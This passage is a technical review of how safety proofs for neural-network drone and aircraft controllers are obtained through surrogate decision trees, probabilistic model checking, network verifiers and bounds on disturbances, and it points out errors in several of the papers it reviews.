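Each drone observes 14 numbers, and trees trained on these alone matched the teacher network on only 78.2% of held-out states. The researchers therefore designed 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within message range. Spatial features raised fidelity to 89.4%, message features to 94.7%, and task features to 97.9%.

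At depth 15, each tree has about 1,800 decision nodes. At depth 20 it has about 4,200, and fidelity rises only to 98.3%. Both trees are too large for a person to read in full. For audits, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the paths that lead to leaves near collisions, which gives subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes.

The type of message greatly affected fidelity. Two other teacher networks, whose messages are lists of continuous numbers, completed the task about as often, but their trees reached only 84.7% and 86.3% fidelity. PRISM needs a finite number of states, so the researchers sorted these messages into 128 clusters. The clustering was probably not the main cause of the lower fidelity, because trees trained on the original continuous messages reached only 85.1%.

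### From trees to a Markov chain

Some of the translation into PRISM is exact. Positions are whole numbers, so a test such as "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12", which gives the same answer for every pair of cells. The translator rejects any test it cannot convert this way, and it rejected none.

A tree's choices are deterministic, but the Markov chain adds randomness at the leaves. If 94% of the held-out samples in a leaf share the leaf's action, the modelled drone takes that action with probability 0.94 and otherwise picks a different action at random. This randomness is meant to represent disagreements between the tree and the network. Those disagreements are not random, however, since they can recur every time a drone meets the same situation. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that the leaf model is conservative. Removing the randomness had little effect on the collision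 probability, which fell from 0.3% to 0.25%.

Farooq and Iqbal also build random starting positions into the model, so their 0.3% figure is an average over starts. The average would be the same if 1% of the starting positions led to a collision 30% of the time and the others never did. When a model has several initial states instead of a random start, PRISM counts a limit as met only if it holds from all of them.

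The paper reports a 94.3% probability that the whole team stays connected throughout the mission, which does not fit the uniformly random starts it describes. Two random cells on this grid are within message range about 34% of the time, so with five drones, at least 19% of random placements leave a given drone out of range of the other four. Either the drones start closer together than the paper indicates, or PRISM checked a different property.

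The size of the model is also puzzling. PRISM found about 160,000 reachable states for each pair of drones. Two drones on 400 cells each already have 160,000 combinations of positions, without counting different messages, velocities or captured targets. Farooq and Iqbal say they will release their code, which other researchers would need to resolve these conflicts.

### The 18 properties

Five of the properties concern safety, six concern progress on the task and seven concern cooperation. All five safety properties held for the team of five:

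| Safety property | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones occupy the same cell at some point | at most 1% | 0.3% |
| A drone violates the boundary at some point | at most 5% | 2.1% |
| The drones always keep a minimum separation | at least 95% | 97.2% |
| The drones become deadlocked at some point | at most 2% | 0.8% |
| The team always stays connected | at least 90% | 94.3% |

The collision property has a gap similar to the one between control instants. PRISM compares positions only after each step, so two drones in neighbouring cells can pass through each other and swap places without this counting as a collision.

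Farooq and Iqbal report that 11 of the other 13 properties held. Two failed because the drones took on different roles in 68.8% of missions, short of the required 75%, and captured all the targets within 200 steps in 43.8%, short of the required 50%.

This last result, a probability of 43.8%, contradicts another one. The paper counts as satisfied a separate property that requires the team to capture at least three targets with a probability of at least 70%. There are only three targets and every mission ends by step 200, so the two properties describe the same event and must have the same probability. The total of 16 satisfied properties therefore contains an error, unless the formulas checked in PRISM differ from the published ones.

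### Adding up the pairs

A joint model of the whole team grows exponentially with the number of drones. Farooq and Iqbal avoid this by checking two drones at a time and adding the results:

P(any collision) ≤ sum over all pairs of P(that pair collides)

By the union bound, the probability that any drones collide during a mission is at most the sum of the collision probabilities for each pair. This holds even if the collisions are related, because the sum counts a mission once for every pair that collides in it, so the sum is never too low. N drones form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or 10 pairs for five drones and 21 for seven. On a desktop computer, the full check took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven.

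The sum is an upper bound only if the probability for each pair is correct. Each drone's behaviour depends on all the drones within message range, so the model of a pair also has to represent the other drones. Farooq and Iqbal replace them with random processes estimated from 1,000 simulated missions. They sort each drone's situation into 48 contexts, based on its region of the grid, its number of neighbours and its distance from them, and record how drones move in each context. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) had already proposed filling an abstract PRISM model with numbers from small simulations.

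The missions covered 44 of the 48 contexts, with a median of 87 samples each. A move that drones make once in a hundred visits would be missing from 87 independent samples about 42% of the time. The researchers assign small probabilities to unseen moves in sparse contexts, using a statistical convention rather than measured frequencies.

They compared the sum with two other estimates:

| Team | Sum over pairs | Comparison |
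|---|---|---|
| 3 drones | 0.12% | 0.10%, from checking the joint model |
| 7 drones | 0.41% | 0.38%, from simulation |

The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on more than the union bound. With three drones, each pair contributes about 0.04%. If the collisions were independent, double counting would add less than 0.0001 percentage points, far less than the gap of 0.02 points. The rest must come from collisions that tend to happen together or from errors in the neighbour model. For seven drones, a simulation of 10,000 missions would have a margin of error of about 0.12 points, too wide to measure a gap of 0.03 points.

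### An error margin larger than the limit

Farooq and Iqbal also estimate how far errors in the neighbour model could add up. They allow an error of 0.08 percentage points for each pair, which for seven drones gives

21 × 0.08 = 1.68 percentage points

Adding the 1.68 points to the estimate of 0.41% gives 2.09%, more than twice the 1% limit, so they are wrong to conclude that the total would still be well below 1%. The total would stay within 1% only if the average error per pair were below 0.028 points.

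The allowance is probably far too large. When the researchers halved the sample data, the whole team's collision probability changed by 0.08 points, and they applied this change to every pair separately. If 0.08 points is the error in the total, the result for seven drones is 0.49%, well within the limit. But halving the data shows only the effect of sample size, not any error from sorting all situations into 48 contexts, which would remain with any amount of data. The researchers partly checked for this error by using 192 contexts that included messages, and the collision probability changed by less than 0.03 points.

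The paper gives an example of ten drones with a collision probability of 0.03% per pair. The probabilities for the 45 pairs add up to 1.35%, which the paper describes as approaching the 1% limit, although the total is already above that limit. The union bound becomes less useful as the team grows, even when the probability for each pair is accurate.

A sounder method would give PRISM a range for each estimated probability and compute the worst case over all the ranges. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe such uncertain Markov models as a way to represent what is unknown in a model built from data. Farooq and Iqbal propose this method as future work. They expect the collision bound to rise from 0.3% to about 0.8%, assuming 99% confidence intervals 3 to 5 percentage points wide. With 87 samples, even an action that never occurred has an interval from 0 to 5.9%, so at least half of the contexts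 would need wider ranges than they assume.

### Simulating the networks

The calculations above concern the trees. To test the teacher networks themselves, Farooq and Iqbal ran them in 10,000 simulated missions and compared six properties:

| Property | Tree model | Networks | Gap (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
| Boundary violation | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
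| Minimum separation kept | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |

Every gap in the table between the tree model and the networks is larger than its 95% margin, though only just for collisions, so the two probably do behave differently. The paper, however, describes the safety gaps as within those margins. The networks did better on all six properties, so the tree model was pessimistic here, but its construction doesn't guarantee that. The table omits two of the safety properties, deadlock and connection.

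Farooq and Iqbal explain the small safety gaps by where the disagreements occur. Only 7% of the disagreements were in states where another drone was within two cells, while 68% were in crowded areas with at least three neighbours in message range. They do not report, however, how often drones are within two cells of each other. If such states are rare, the trees could still disagree with the networks unusually often in them.

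For the collision limit, the simulation is stronger evidence about the networks than the tree model is. A rate of 0.2% means about 20 collisions in 10,000 missions, so the true rate in this simulator is very likely below 0.4%. This kind of method, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues call statistical model checking, estimates a probability from simulated runs, states how accurate the estimate is, and doesn't need a tree. The tree is more useful for finding out why a property fails. When the drones did not specialise enough, the researchers could see that the relevant splits mainly used the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in range, with no feature for an assigned role.

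The simulation and the tree model apply only to the assumed starting positions and the message range of 8 cells. Farooq and Iqbal warn that the swarm could be less safe if the drones start in clusters or near the boundary.

### Where the 1% limit comes from

Farooq and Iqbal attribute the 1% limit to Advisory Circular 90-48 of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which they say requires unmanned aircraft to have a probability below 1% of losing safe separation. The edition they cite, *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (1983), advises human pilots on how to look out for other aircraft. It sets no such limit and does not mention drones.

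Later editions do not contain the limit either. The FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2016) mentions small drones only as a hazard that pilots may see too late to avoid. *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022) advises pilots to watch for them but does not require it. The 1% limit therefore has no basis in this circular, and meeting it is not evidence of compliance with an aviation standard. Even at the reported 0.3%, a team that flew ten missions a day would have a collision about once a month.

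## Whether a proof about the tree holds for the network

There are four ways to connect a proof about a surrogate tree to the controller that flies the aircraft:

| Option | What engineers must establish | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fly the tree | The flight software implements the tree correctly | Rougher or weaker control |
| Bound the difference | The two commands never differ by more than a stated amount | A check of the network on every leaf region, and a wider safe set |
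| Convert the network exactly | A new tree chooses the network's action in every state | A tree that may be too large to verify or read |
| Sample the agreement | Tree and network usually agree on test states | No proof about the network |

### Flying the tree

If the tree flies the aircraft instead of the network, the proof applies directly to the deployed controller. However, the tree usually controls the aircraft less well; for example, constant leaves can cause rapid switching. Engineers also have to test the tree separately, because tests of the network no longer count as evidence. If the tree flies well enough, the network is needed only for training.

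### Why sampled agreement is not a proof

The swarm's trees matched their networks on 97.9% of held-out states. If every step were independent, the chance that one drone's tree and network agree throughout a 200-step flight would be

0.979²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4%. For 99% of flights to contain no disagreement, the agreement per step would have to be about 99.995%.

Real disagreements tend to cluster, which leaves more flights free of them, but the average remains about four per 200 steps.

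A disagreement is harmless if the drone stays inside the set of states that the proof covers. In the climb-rate example, the tree commands −2 above a climb rate of 0.2, +2 at or below −0.2, and 0 in between. With gusts of up to 0.5, the drone never leaves the band from −0.25 to 0.25. Consider two invented networks:

- One copies the tree except between 0.24 and 0.25, where it commands +2. It agrees with the tree on 98% of the band. But from those states the next climb rate is at least 0.39, so the drone leaves the band.
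- The other starts correcting at ±0.1 instead of ±0.2. It disagrees with the tree on 40% of the band, yet the drone stays within ±0.15 once it is there.

The network with 98% agreement violates the guarantee, even though the one with 60% agreement satisfies it. Sampling would also rarely find the dangerous states, because the drone reaches them only when a strong gust hits it near the edge of the middle leaf.

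A larger sample reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Even if the tree and network agree on all of 100,000 independent test states, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 0.003%, at 95% confidence. At 50 actions a second, that is up to about five disagreements an hour on flights that resemble the sample.

Samples can support a proof if engineers also know how fast the network's output can change with the state. They can then use each sample to bound the output at all nearby states, and a fine enough grid covers the whole region. But with 100 grid points per variable, a six-variable quadrotor model needs a trillion samples.

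Simulating the networks themselves, as in the swarm study, measures collisions directly but is still testing.

### Treating the difference as extra wind

A proof that already allows for wind may have room for imitation errors as well. Let u be the tree's command and û the network's, and suppose they never differ by more than E. The climb-rate drone under the network then follows

v′ = v + 0.1(û + w) = v + 0.1(u + (û − u) + w)

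The last two terms together lie between −(W + E) and W + E, where W is the wind limit. To the tree's proof, the imitation error is just more wind. That proof covers every pattern of gusts within its limit, including gusts that depend on the drone's state, so its result carries over with W + E in place of W:

W + E ≤ 2 and h = 0.2 + 0.1(W + E)

Here h is the half-width of the invariant band. With W = 0.5 and E = 0.8, W + E is 1.3 and the band widens from ±0.25 to ±0.33. At this wind limit, E can be at most 1.5.

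The bound on E has to hold throughout the wider band. Since h never exceeds 0.4 under these conditions, proving the bound from −0.4 to 0.4 is enough.

If the network commands +2 in a state where the tree commands −2, then E = 4 and the total is 4.5, so the proof no longer applies, however rare that state is. The proof also fails to apply if they choose neighbouring actions, because commanding 0 instead of −2 gives E = 2 and a total of 2.5. For a controller with a few widely spaced actions, this method therefore tends to require complete agreement between the network and the tree.

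A network may still be safe when the proof no longer holds for it. The network that starts correcting at ±0.1 also has E = 2, but its extra corrections push the drone towards zero. The method ignores their direction and assumes that every difference from the tree pushes the drone in the worst direction.

Another obstacle to E = 0.8 in this example is that the tree's command jumps from 0 to −2 at v = 0.2, while the output of an ordinary network with a continuous thrust command has no jumps. A network output of −1 there differs from the tree's command by 1 on both sides of the threshold, and any other output differs by more on one side. So E is at least 1, half the size of the jump, and the band is at least ±0.35.

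A linear leaf removes the jump. Suppose the middle leaf commands u = −10v, which reaches exactly ±2 at the thresholds. The leaf's correction then cancels the current climb rate, leaving

v′ = 0.1(û − u + w)

With the same W and E, the drone now stays within ±0.13. The better surrogate allows the small error and gives a much tighter guarantee.

Engineers can also enforce the limit in flight. The software runs both controllers and moves the network's command to the nearest permitted value if it differs from the tree's by more than 0.8. If the tree commands −2, a mistaken +2 from the network becomes −1.2. The drone with the three-leaf tree then stays within ±0.33 whatever the network outputs. This is a simple form of safety shield, a component that overrides unsafe commands. The modified controller may fly differently from the original network, so engineers need to test its performance again.

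In other aircraft models, a command error can have a different effect from wind of the same size. In the quadrotor model from the reachability study, an error of 0.01 radians in pitch changes the horizontal acceleration by about 0.1 metres per second squared. That model has no disturbance term, so its proof has no stated allowance for imitation errors. Engineers would have to repeat the calculation with an error term before applying it to a network that does not match the tree exactly.

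A proof needs an upper limit on E, and an average error gives only a lower one. Al-Tamari and Kadour recommend bounding the difference between teacher and tree, but they measured its mean square, and the square root of that cannot exceed the largest error in the sample.

To obtain it, engineers can use a network verifier to check, leaf by leaf, whether the network's command ever differs too much from the tree's. Each check involves one copy of the network, without dynamics or a sequence of time steps, so it is usually much easier than verifying the network in closed loop. Setting a separate limit for each leaf also helps. In the three-leaf example, the condition W + E ≤ 2 is essential only in the two outer leaves, because a larger error in the middle leaf only widens the band.

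### The aircraft-taxiing benchmark

Researchers have tried checks of this kind on a simulated aircraft, although one on the ground. The controller comes from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). It steers a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second, using images from a camera on the right wing, which a flight simulator supplied. The network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle:

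φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

No verifier can check every possible photograph of a runway. A second network therefore generates an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image from p, θ and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. When joined, the two networks form a single ReLU network with four inputs.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, replaced this network with simple local formulas. They divided the range of p and θ into 16,384 cells, fitted a linear formula to the network's output in each, and added a margin for the error. The result resembles a surrogate tree with 16,384 linear leaves, although each formula has to hold slightly beyond its own cell because the aircraft moves during a time step. For every input x in such a region, the network has to satisfy

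A·x + b + L ≤ network(x) ≤ A·x + b + U

where A·x + b is the linear formula, and L and U are the lower and upper margins. They play the roles of −E and +E. If the network estimated p and θ perfectly, its output would follow the steering rule, which is already linear, so the margins mainly reflect its estimation errors.

Using these formulas and margins, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues calculated that the aircraft would stay on the runway from 84% of the state space. They then tried to prove the margins with two network verifiers. The tools gave no answer for about 80% of the cells, and most queries still timed out when one tool was allowed 12 hours per query. In the remaining cells, most margins held, but a few failed by around 5%. They widened the margins by 10% and repeated the runway calculation, which gave 83%. Most of the wider margins remained unproved, so the runway result depends on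 their being correct.

The researchers suspected that the form of the query caused the difficulty. Verifiers normally check the output against fixed limits, but here the limits depend on the input. They worked around this by adding connections that copy the inputs to the output layer.

Their queries became the LinearizeNN benchmark, which appears in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), has the latest results. Nine tools solved all 60 instances, verifying 59 margins and falsifying one. The time limits averaged 15 minutes per instance.

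One of the nine, SobolBox, relies on samples and optimisation, so its "verified" results are not proofs, but the other eight reached the same answers. The instances were not trivial, since SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that calculates bounds without splitting the problem into cases, verified only 14 margins.

The progress since 2024 is substantial, but it does not complete the taxiing proof. The 60 instances cover at most 60 of the 16,384 cells, and the benchmark's description does not explain how its proposers chose them. A closed-loop proof needs a valid margin in every cell the aircraft can reach. Completing the proof would also require widening the falsified margin and repeating the runway calculation with the new value.

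The verifiers can also make mistakes. In the competition's regular track, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, although both tools solved the whole taxiing benchmark. Rounding can change the result for an input extremely close to the limit, so engineers should use a slightly wider margin in the closed-loop proof than the one they verified.

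### Converting the network exactly

Engineers can sometimes calculate a tree that behaves identically to a network, instead of training one to imitate it. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree* (Chang, Dahlin et al., 2023) does this for ReLU networks that score a fixed list of actions and choose the one with the highest score. The paper calls the result a soft decision tree, but each state follows a single path to one leaf, so it works like an ordinary tree with slanted splits.

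The algorithm starts with all states at the top of the tree and applies three rules at every node:

1. If a hidden unit is on for some states at the node and off for others, split the states there.
2. If no unit can still change, each action's score is a linear formula. If different actions can win in different states, split where two of their scores are equal.
3. If only one action can win, make a leaf with that action.

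Suppose a small network controls the climb-rate drone. It gives "hold" a constant score of 0.1, "descend" a score of max(0, v − 0.1), and "climb" a score of max(0, −v − 0.1). The network has two hidden units, one for the "descend" score and one for the "climb" score.

The first split separates the states above v = 0.1, where the "descend" unit is on. The "climb" unit is always off in that branch, so it needs no split. The branch splits only at v = 0.2, where the scores of "descend" and "hold" cross. The branch with v ≤ 0.1 splits at −0.1, and the states below −0.1 are split again at −0.2. The resulting tree has five leaves and makes the same choices as the three-leaf tree, if ties go to "climb" first and then to "hold". Three of its leaves command "hold", because the algorithm also separates states where the network uses different formulas but chooses the same action.

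The algorithm prunes impossible splits as it builds the tree. At each node, it solves a linear program to check whether any state there could turn a given unit on or off, and creates a branch only if one could. Without pruning, a network with two hidden layers of 32 units would need a separate path for each of 2⁶⁴ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10¹⁹.

Chang and colleagues prove that the converted tree and the network choose the same action for every input. A safety proof for the tree is then also a proof for the network in the same model, and a counterexample for the tree is a real fault in the network. Neither holds for a distilled tree. The equivalence assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding can still change the action for inputs very close to a split.

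The tree is easier for an SMT solver to handle because its tests depend directly on the state. Encoding the network requires an extra variable for every hidden unit at every time step. Chang and colleagues measured the difference on Mountain Car and cart-pole.

They first encoded whole runs as single formulas. For Mountain Car, they used a network with one hidden unit, which converts to a three-leaf tree. The solver exceeded its 60,000-second limit (almost 17 hours) on runs longer than 38 steps with the network and 64 steps with the tree. For the cart and pole, it failed beyond ten steps with every controller.

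The researchers then calculated reachable sets one or two steps at a time, enclosing each in a box, which made longer runs practical. Verification was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network for Mountain Car over 200 steps, and up to twice as fast for the cart and pole over 25 steps. The advantage grew with the number of layers in the network. Both sides of the comparison used the researchers' own solver, so the speed-ups show the benefit of rewriting the network for that solver. They don't show that the method is faster than the specialised verifiers in the competition.

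Size is the main limit. For n state variables and H hidden layers of m units each, and a fixed number of actions, the number of nodes grows at most in proportion to

(mⁿ / n!)^H

Chang and colleagues correctly describe this growth as polynomial in the width m, but the exponent is nH, the number of state variables times the number of hidden layers. Doubling the width of a network with two hidden layers can therefore multiply the bound by 16 with two state variables and by 256 with four. They converted every test network in under a minute, but the cart-and-pole networks in their reachability tests had only eight units per hidden layer. For a network the size of the racing drone's, with 24 inputs and three layers of 64 units, the same counting argument gives a bound of about 10⁵³ regions. The true number could be far smaller, but the bound does not guarantee that conversion would finish.

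For the taxiing aircraft, *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) combines modified versions of the image generator and controller with a learned model of the aircraft's motion, and divides the resulting closed loop into its exact linear regions. The closed loop has 93,298 regions, although it has only two state variables.

An exact tree of that size is not interpretable in practice, because each split can depend on a weighted sum of all the state variables and many neighbouring leaves may repeat the same action. A distilled tree is readable because it discards details that an exact tree must keep whenever they affect the network's choice. The exact tree also takes longer to run as the network gains layers, so Chang and colleagues propose using the tree for verification and the network in operation. Networks with smooth units such as tanh have no exact tree of this kind.

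## Known dynamics and bounded disturbances

Even with a proof about the deployed controller, whether tree or network, engineers still have to show that the model used in the proof covers the real aircraft. The model consists of equations for how the aircraft moves and a bound on everything those equations leave out.

### The assumption in symbols

Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, write the assumption in its usual form:

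x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), with w(t) in W at every step t

The function f is known, and W is a specified bounded set. In the climb-rate example, W was a number that stood for the range from −W to W. A proof covers every sequence of disturbances that stays in W, so it doesn't depend on how likely each gust is.

In many models the disturbance simply adds to the predicted next state. Engineers can then calculate it from a flight record:

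w(t) = x(t+1) − f(x(t), u(t), 0)

This difference, called the residual, contains every error in the prediction, whatever its cause. A safety proof has to allow for all of these effects together:

- Wind pushes the aircraft, both steadily and in gusts.
- Simple equations leave out some aerodynamic effects, such as the air that a drone's rotors throw against a nearby wall.
- Motors and control surfaces lag behind their commands. Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, simulate a 4.9-kilogram aircraft whose elevator has a time constant of 0.071 seconds. In one control step of 0.04 seconds, it makes only about 43% of a commanded change.
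- Sensors misread the state, so the controller responds to a slightly wrong one. In the same simulation, airspeed readings have a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, at a normal airspeed of 21.
- A payload changes the mass, and thrust falls as the battery drains.
- A motor can lose power, or a wing can suffer damage.

Some of these effects are awkward to treat as disturbances. The elevator's angle depends on earlier commands, so its lag is predictable. Engineers can add the actual angle to the state and use f to predict it, which allows a smaller W but adds a variable for the verifier to handle.

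### Whether the dynamics are known

Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their Atari Pong tree never loses, because the game's dynamics were unavailable. They argue that this is rarely a problem for robots, since models exist for most of them, including the walking robot Atlas. Good equations exist for a quadrotor hovering in open air, but a proof also needs a bound on their error in every state it covers. This bound is harder to find near the ground, at stall and after damage.

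Near a surface, the air from the rotors bounces back at the drone. Hadjiloizou and colleagues flew a small Crazyflie drone between two walls that gradually closed in, and the disturbances generally grew as the gap narrowed. A single W for the whole flight would have to be large enough for the narrowest point. W can instead depend on position, but engineers then need measurements from many positions.

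A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and its lift then stops growing and usually drops. The model that Marquis and colleagues use cannot represent this because its vertical force coefficient is a linear function of that angle, so each extra degree adds the same force. Past the stall, the model's error keeps growing, and no fixed W covers it at every angle. Engineers can still use such a model if they also prove that the aircraft never reaches the stall. They can prove this step by step by showing that a moderate angle keeps the error within W, which in turn keeps the next angle moderate.

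Damage changes the equations themselves. In *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Tiwari studies a controller of the kind that NASA tested on its modified F-15, and adds an unknown term to the aircraft's dynamics to represent the damage. A neural network in the controller estimates this term during flight and compensates for it. Let e be the error in roll, pitch or yaw rate, I the accumulated error over time, and δ the part of the damage that the network fails to cancel. On each axis,

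rate of change of e = −Kp·e − Ki·I + δ

where Kp and Ki are fixed, positive gains. Now take V = e² + Ki·I². Its rate of change is −2Kp·e² + 2eδ, which is negative whenever e is larger in size than δ/Kp. If δ never exceeds 1 in size, V falls steadily for as long as the error is above 1. V cannot become negative, so the error must eventually come back to 1 or below, whatever the damage. (Tiwari reports a factor of 10 in place of Ki. That matches none of the three gains in the paper, which are 12.25, 6.25 and 4, but the proof works with Ki itself.)

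The proof assumes that the network keeps δ below 1, which is no easier to guarantee than a direct limit on the damage. The error can also rise above 1 again for a while. The argument that models exist is therefore reasonable for ordinary flight in open air, but it gives little support to a proof that has to cover landings, stalls or damage.

### Weak thrust and late commands

The climb-rate example shows how much a small change in the dynamics can matter. Its tree commands +2 when the climb rate is at or below −0.2, −2 when it is above 0.2, and 0 in between. These commands keep the climb rate within ±0.25 in gusts of up to 0.5.

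Suppose each command has only k times its intended effect:

v′ = v + 0.1(k·u + w)

At the top of the band, the tree commands −2 and the worst gust adds W, so the climb rate stops rising only if

W ≤ 2k

With W = 0.5, k must be at least 0.25. The band stays the same for any k from 0.25 up to 2, where overshoot becomes a problem. However, a drone outside the band returns to it much more slowly when k is small. Against a steady gust of 0.5, a drone climbing at 1 metre per second returns to the band in half a second if k = 1 and in 7.5 seconds if k = 0.3.

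This calculation assumes that the drone's hover thrust is still correct. If a weak battery reduces all the thrust by the same factor, the upward acceleration from the motors is k(g + u), where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The drone then sinks whenever the tree commands 0. To stop the descent, the command of +2 has to overcome the missing hover thrust as well as the gust:

k(g + 2) ≥ g + W

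With W = 0.5, k must now be at least 0.87. A thrust loss of 13% or a package that adds 15% to the drone's mass is enough to invalidate the proof. Software that measures and corrects the hover thrust would restore the limit of 0.25.

Engineers could also treat lost thrust as extra wind, as with imitation errors. If the hover thrust is correct, the missing part of a command is at most 2(1 − k), and adding it to W gives the same condition, W ≤ 2k. But at k = 0.25, the proved band widens from ±0.25 to ±0.4, because the wind version allows the loss to act at any time, including when the tree commands no thrust and none can be lost.

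A late command does more harm here. If the tree's command takes effect one control period late, a gust can raise the drone's climb rate from 0.2 to 0.25. The drone then applies the command the tree chose at 0.2, which was 0, so a second gust can raise the climb rate to 0.30, outside the proved band.

The worst case is higher still. If the drone spends two periods at −0.2, the tree issues two climb commands, and both arrive late. With upward gusts, the climb rate then goes from −0.20 to 0.05, 0.30 and finally 0.35. Checking the possible commands shows that 0.35 is the maximum, so the band with delay is ±0.35. A solver can check this if the engineers add the waiting command to the state, which leaves the dynamics piecewise-linear. Treating the delay as extra wind would fail, as it did for a network that commanded 0 instead of −2.

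If sensor error can make the measured climb rate wrong by 0.05, the drone may actually be climbing at 0.25 when the tree still commands 0. A gust can then raise the climb rate to 0.30, so the band without delay is ±0.30.

### Gusts with no upper limit

Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021), in *A Few Lessons Learned in Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, distinguish two kinds of wind model. A discrete gust has a fixed direction and a smooth profile. Its speed at time t is

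(A/2)·(1 − cos(πt/δ)), for t from 0 to 2δ

so it rises to a peak of A and falls back to zero. Bernini and colleagues chose this model because engineers widely use it in aircraft certification, where they test dozens of gusts of different strengths and lengths. The peak gives a natural limit for W, once the engineers have converted the wind speed into an acceleration of the particular aircraft.

The second kind, which includes the Dryden and von Kármán models, generates turbulence as filtered random noise. It is more realistic because gusts of all sizes follow one another irregularly. But gust speeds in the Dryden model have a Gaussian distribution, which has no upper limit, so a gust will eventually exceed W, however large W is.

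A common compromise is to set W at three standard deviations. A Gaussian disturbance stays inside that range 99.73% of the time, but a flight has many steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one larger disturbance in 600 steps is

1 − 0.9973⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

or about 80%. At the climb-rate drone's ten steps a second, 600 steps take one minute. Real gusts last for several steps, so the large ones come in clusters. That leaves more flights without any, but a gust that persists is also more dangerous than a single jolt.

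When a disturbance exceeds W, the proof no longer guarantees anything, but the drone does not necessarily crash. For example, a gust of 0.7 has no serious effect on the climb-rate drone at a climb rate of 0. At 0.2, the gust carries the drone to 0.27, just outside the band, and the tree brings the drone straight back if the next gust is within the limit. Under a steady gust above 2, however, the tree could never stop the climb.

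A wider limit can make exceedances rare and still keep the band narrow. If 0.5 is three standard deviations in this example, a limit of 0.72 (4.3 standard deviations) reduces the chance of an exceedance in a minute to 1%. A limit of 0.86 reduces the chance in an hour to 1% and widens the band only to ±0.29. These figures depend on the far tails of the bell curve, where real wind may behave differently and engineers have few measurements.

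Testing a controller under a few kinds of disturbance does not replace a bound on the disturbances it will face. In simulation, Bernini and colleagues' best learned controllers handled wind better than a weak motor. They held the commanded rotation rates closely enough 99.5% of the time in normal conditions and 97.4% in gusts of up to 10 metres per second, but 81.6% when one motor could lose up to a fifth of its maximum power. Networks that trained with such faults and received the size of the power loss as an input did no better, at 79.0% for the same learning algorithm.

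### The cost of a larger bound

A larger W makes the assumption more likely to hold but the proof harder to obtain. If the drone in the climb-rate example must stay within ±0.3, the proof works only up to W = 1. Above W = 2, even a better proof technique would not help, because the model then includes gusts that can push the drone outside that range despite the controller.

In reachability analysis, a larger W also spreads the reachable states across more of the tree's thresholds, so the verifier may run out of memory or report a possible collision even when the controller is safe. Engineers therefore want the smallest W that covers the disturbances the real aircraft will encounter.

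### Bounds from flight data

The most direct way to find W is to fly the aircraft, calculate the residual at every step and enclose the residuals with some margin. Marquis and colleagues similarly used flight data to bound the errors in six aerodynamic coefficients and how fast each error could change. A bound on the rate helps a proof because it excludes disturbances that jump from one extreme to the other at every step. To use this bound, the verifier has to include the current error in the state.

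They then trained a second network as an adversary, which chose coefficient errors within these limits to push the simulated aircraft off its path. It mostly kept the errors at their limits. Against random errors, their best learned controller averaged 2.29 metres from its path over 1,000 trials, and against the adversary it averaged 2.77 metres. The average of the largest deviation in each trial rose from 6.50 to 8.02 metres. Random tests therefore understate how far disturbances within the same limits can push the aircraft off its path. Testing against the adversary gives no guarantee either, since it may not have learned the worst sequence of errors.

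Engineers can check a proposed W with a conformance test, which uses new flight records to check whether, at every step, some disturbance in W would take the model from the recorded state to the next one. A single failure shows that W is too small, as when the racing drone's measured forces sometimes left the 30% range of its simulator. A pass is weaker evidence because it covers only the weather, speeds and manoeuvres in the records, so even many flights in calm air cannot validate a limit for storms.

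### Learning the bound during flight

A fixed disturbance bound W has to cover the worst part of a flight, even if the air is calm for the rest. Hadjiloizou and colleagues instead update W while the drone is flying. At each step, a linear model uses recent states, actions and disturbances to predict the mean and standard deviation of the disturbances over the next few steps. The new W extends three standard deviations on either side of the predicted mean.

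The method uses this W to check every action a learning controller proposes. It computes all the states the drone could reach and requires that they avoid the walls and that the drone can return from them to its present state. If either condition fails, a classical controller acts instead and the network skips that training step.

The researchers flew the Crazyflie through the narrowing passage five times with learned bounds and five times with fixed worst-case bounds. In the passage, the check accepted 63.1% of actions with learned bounds and 24.99% with fixed ones, averaged over small squares of floor. The smaller sets produced by the learned bounds therefore gave the network far more opportunity to act and learn.

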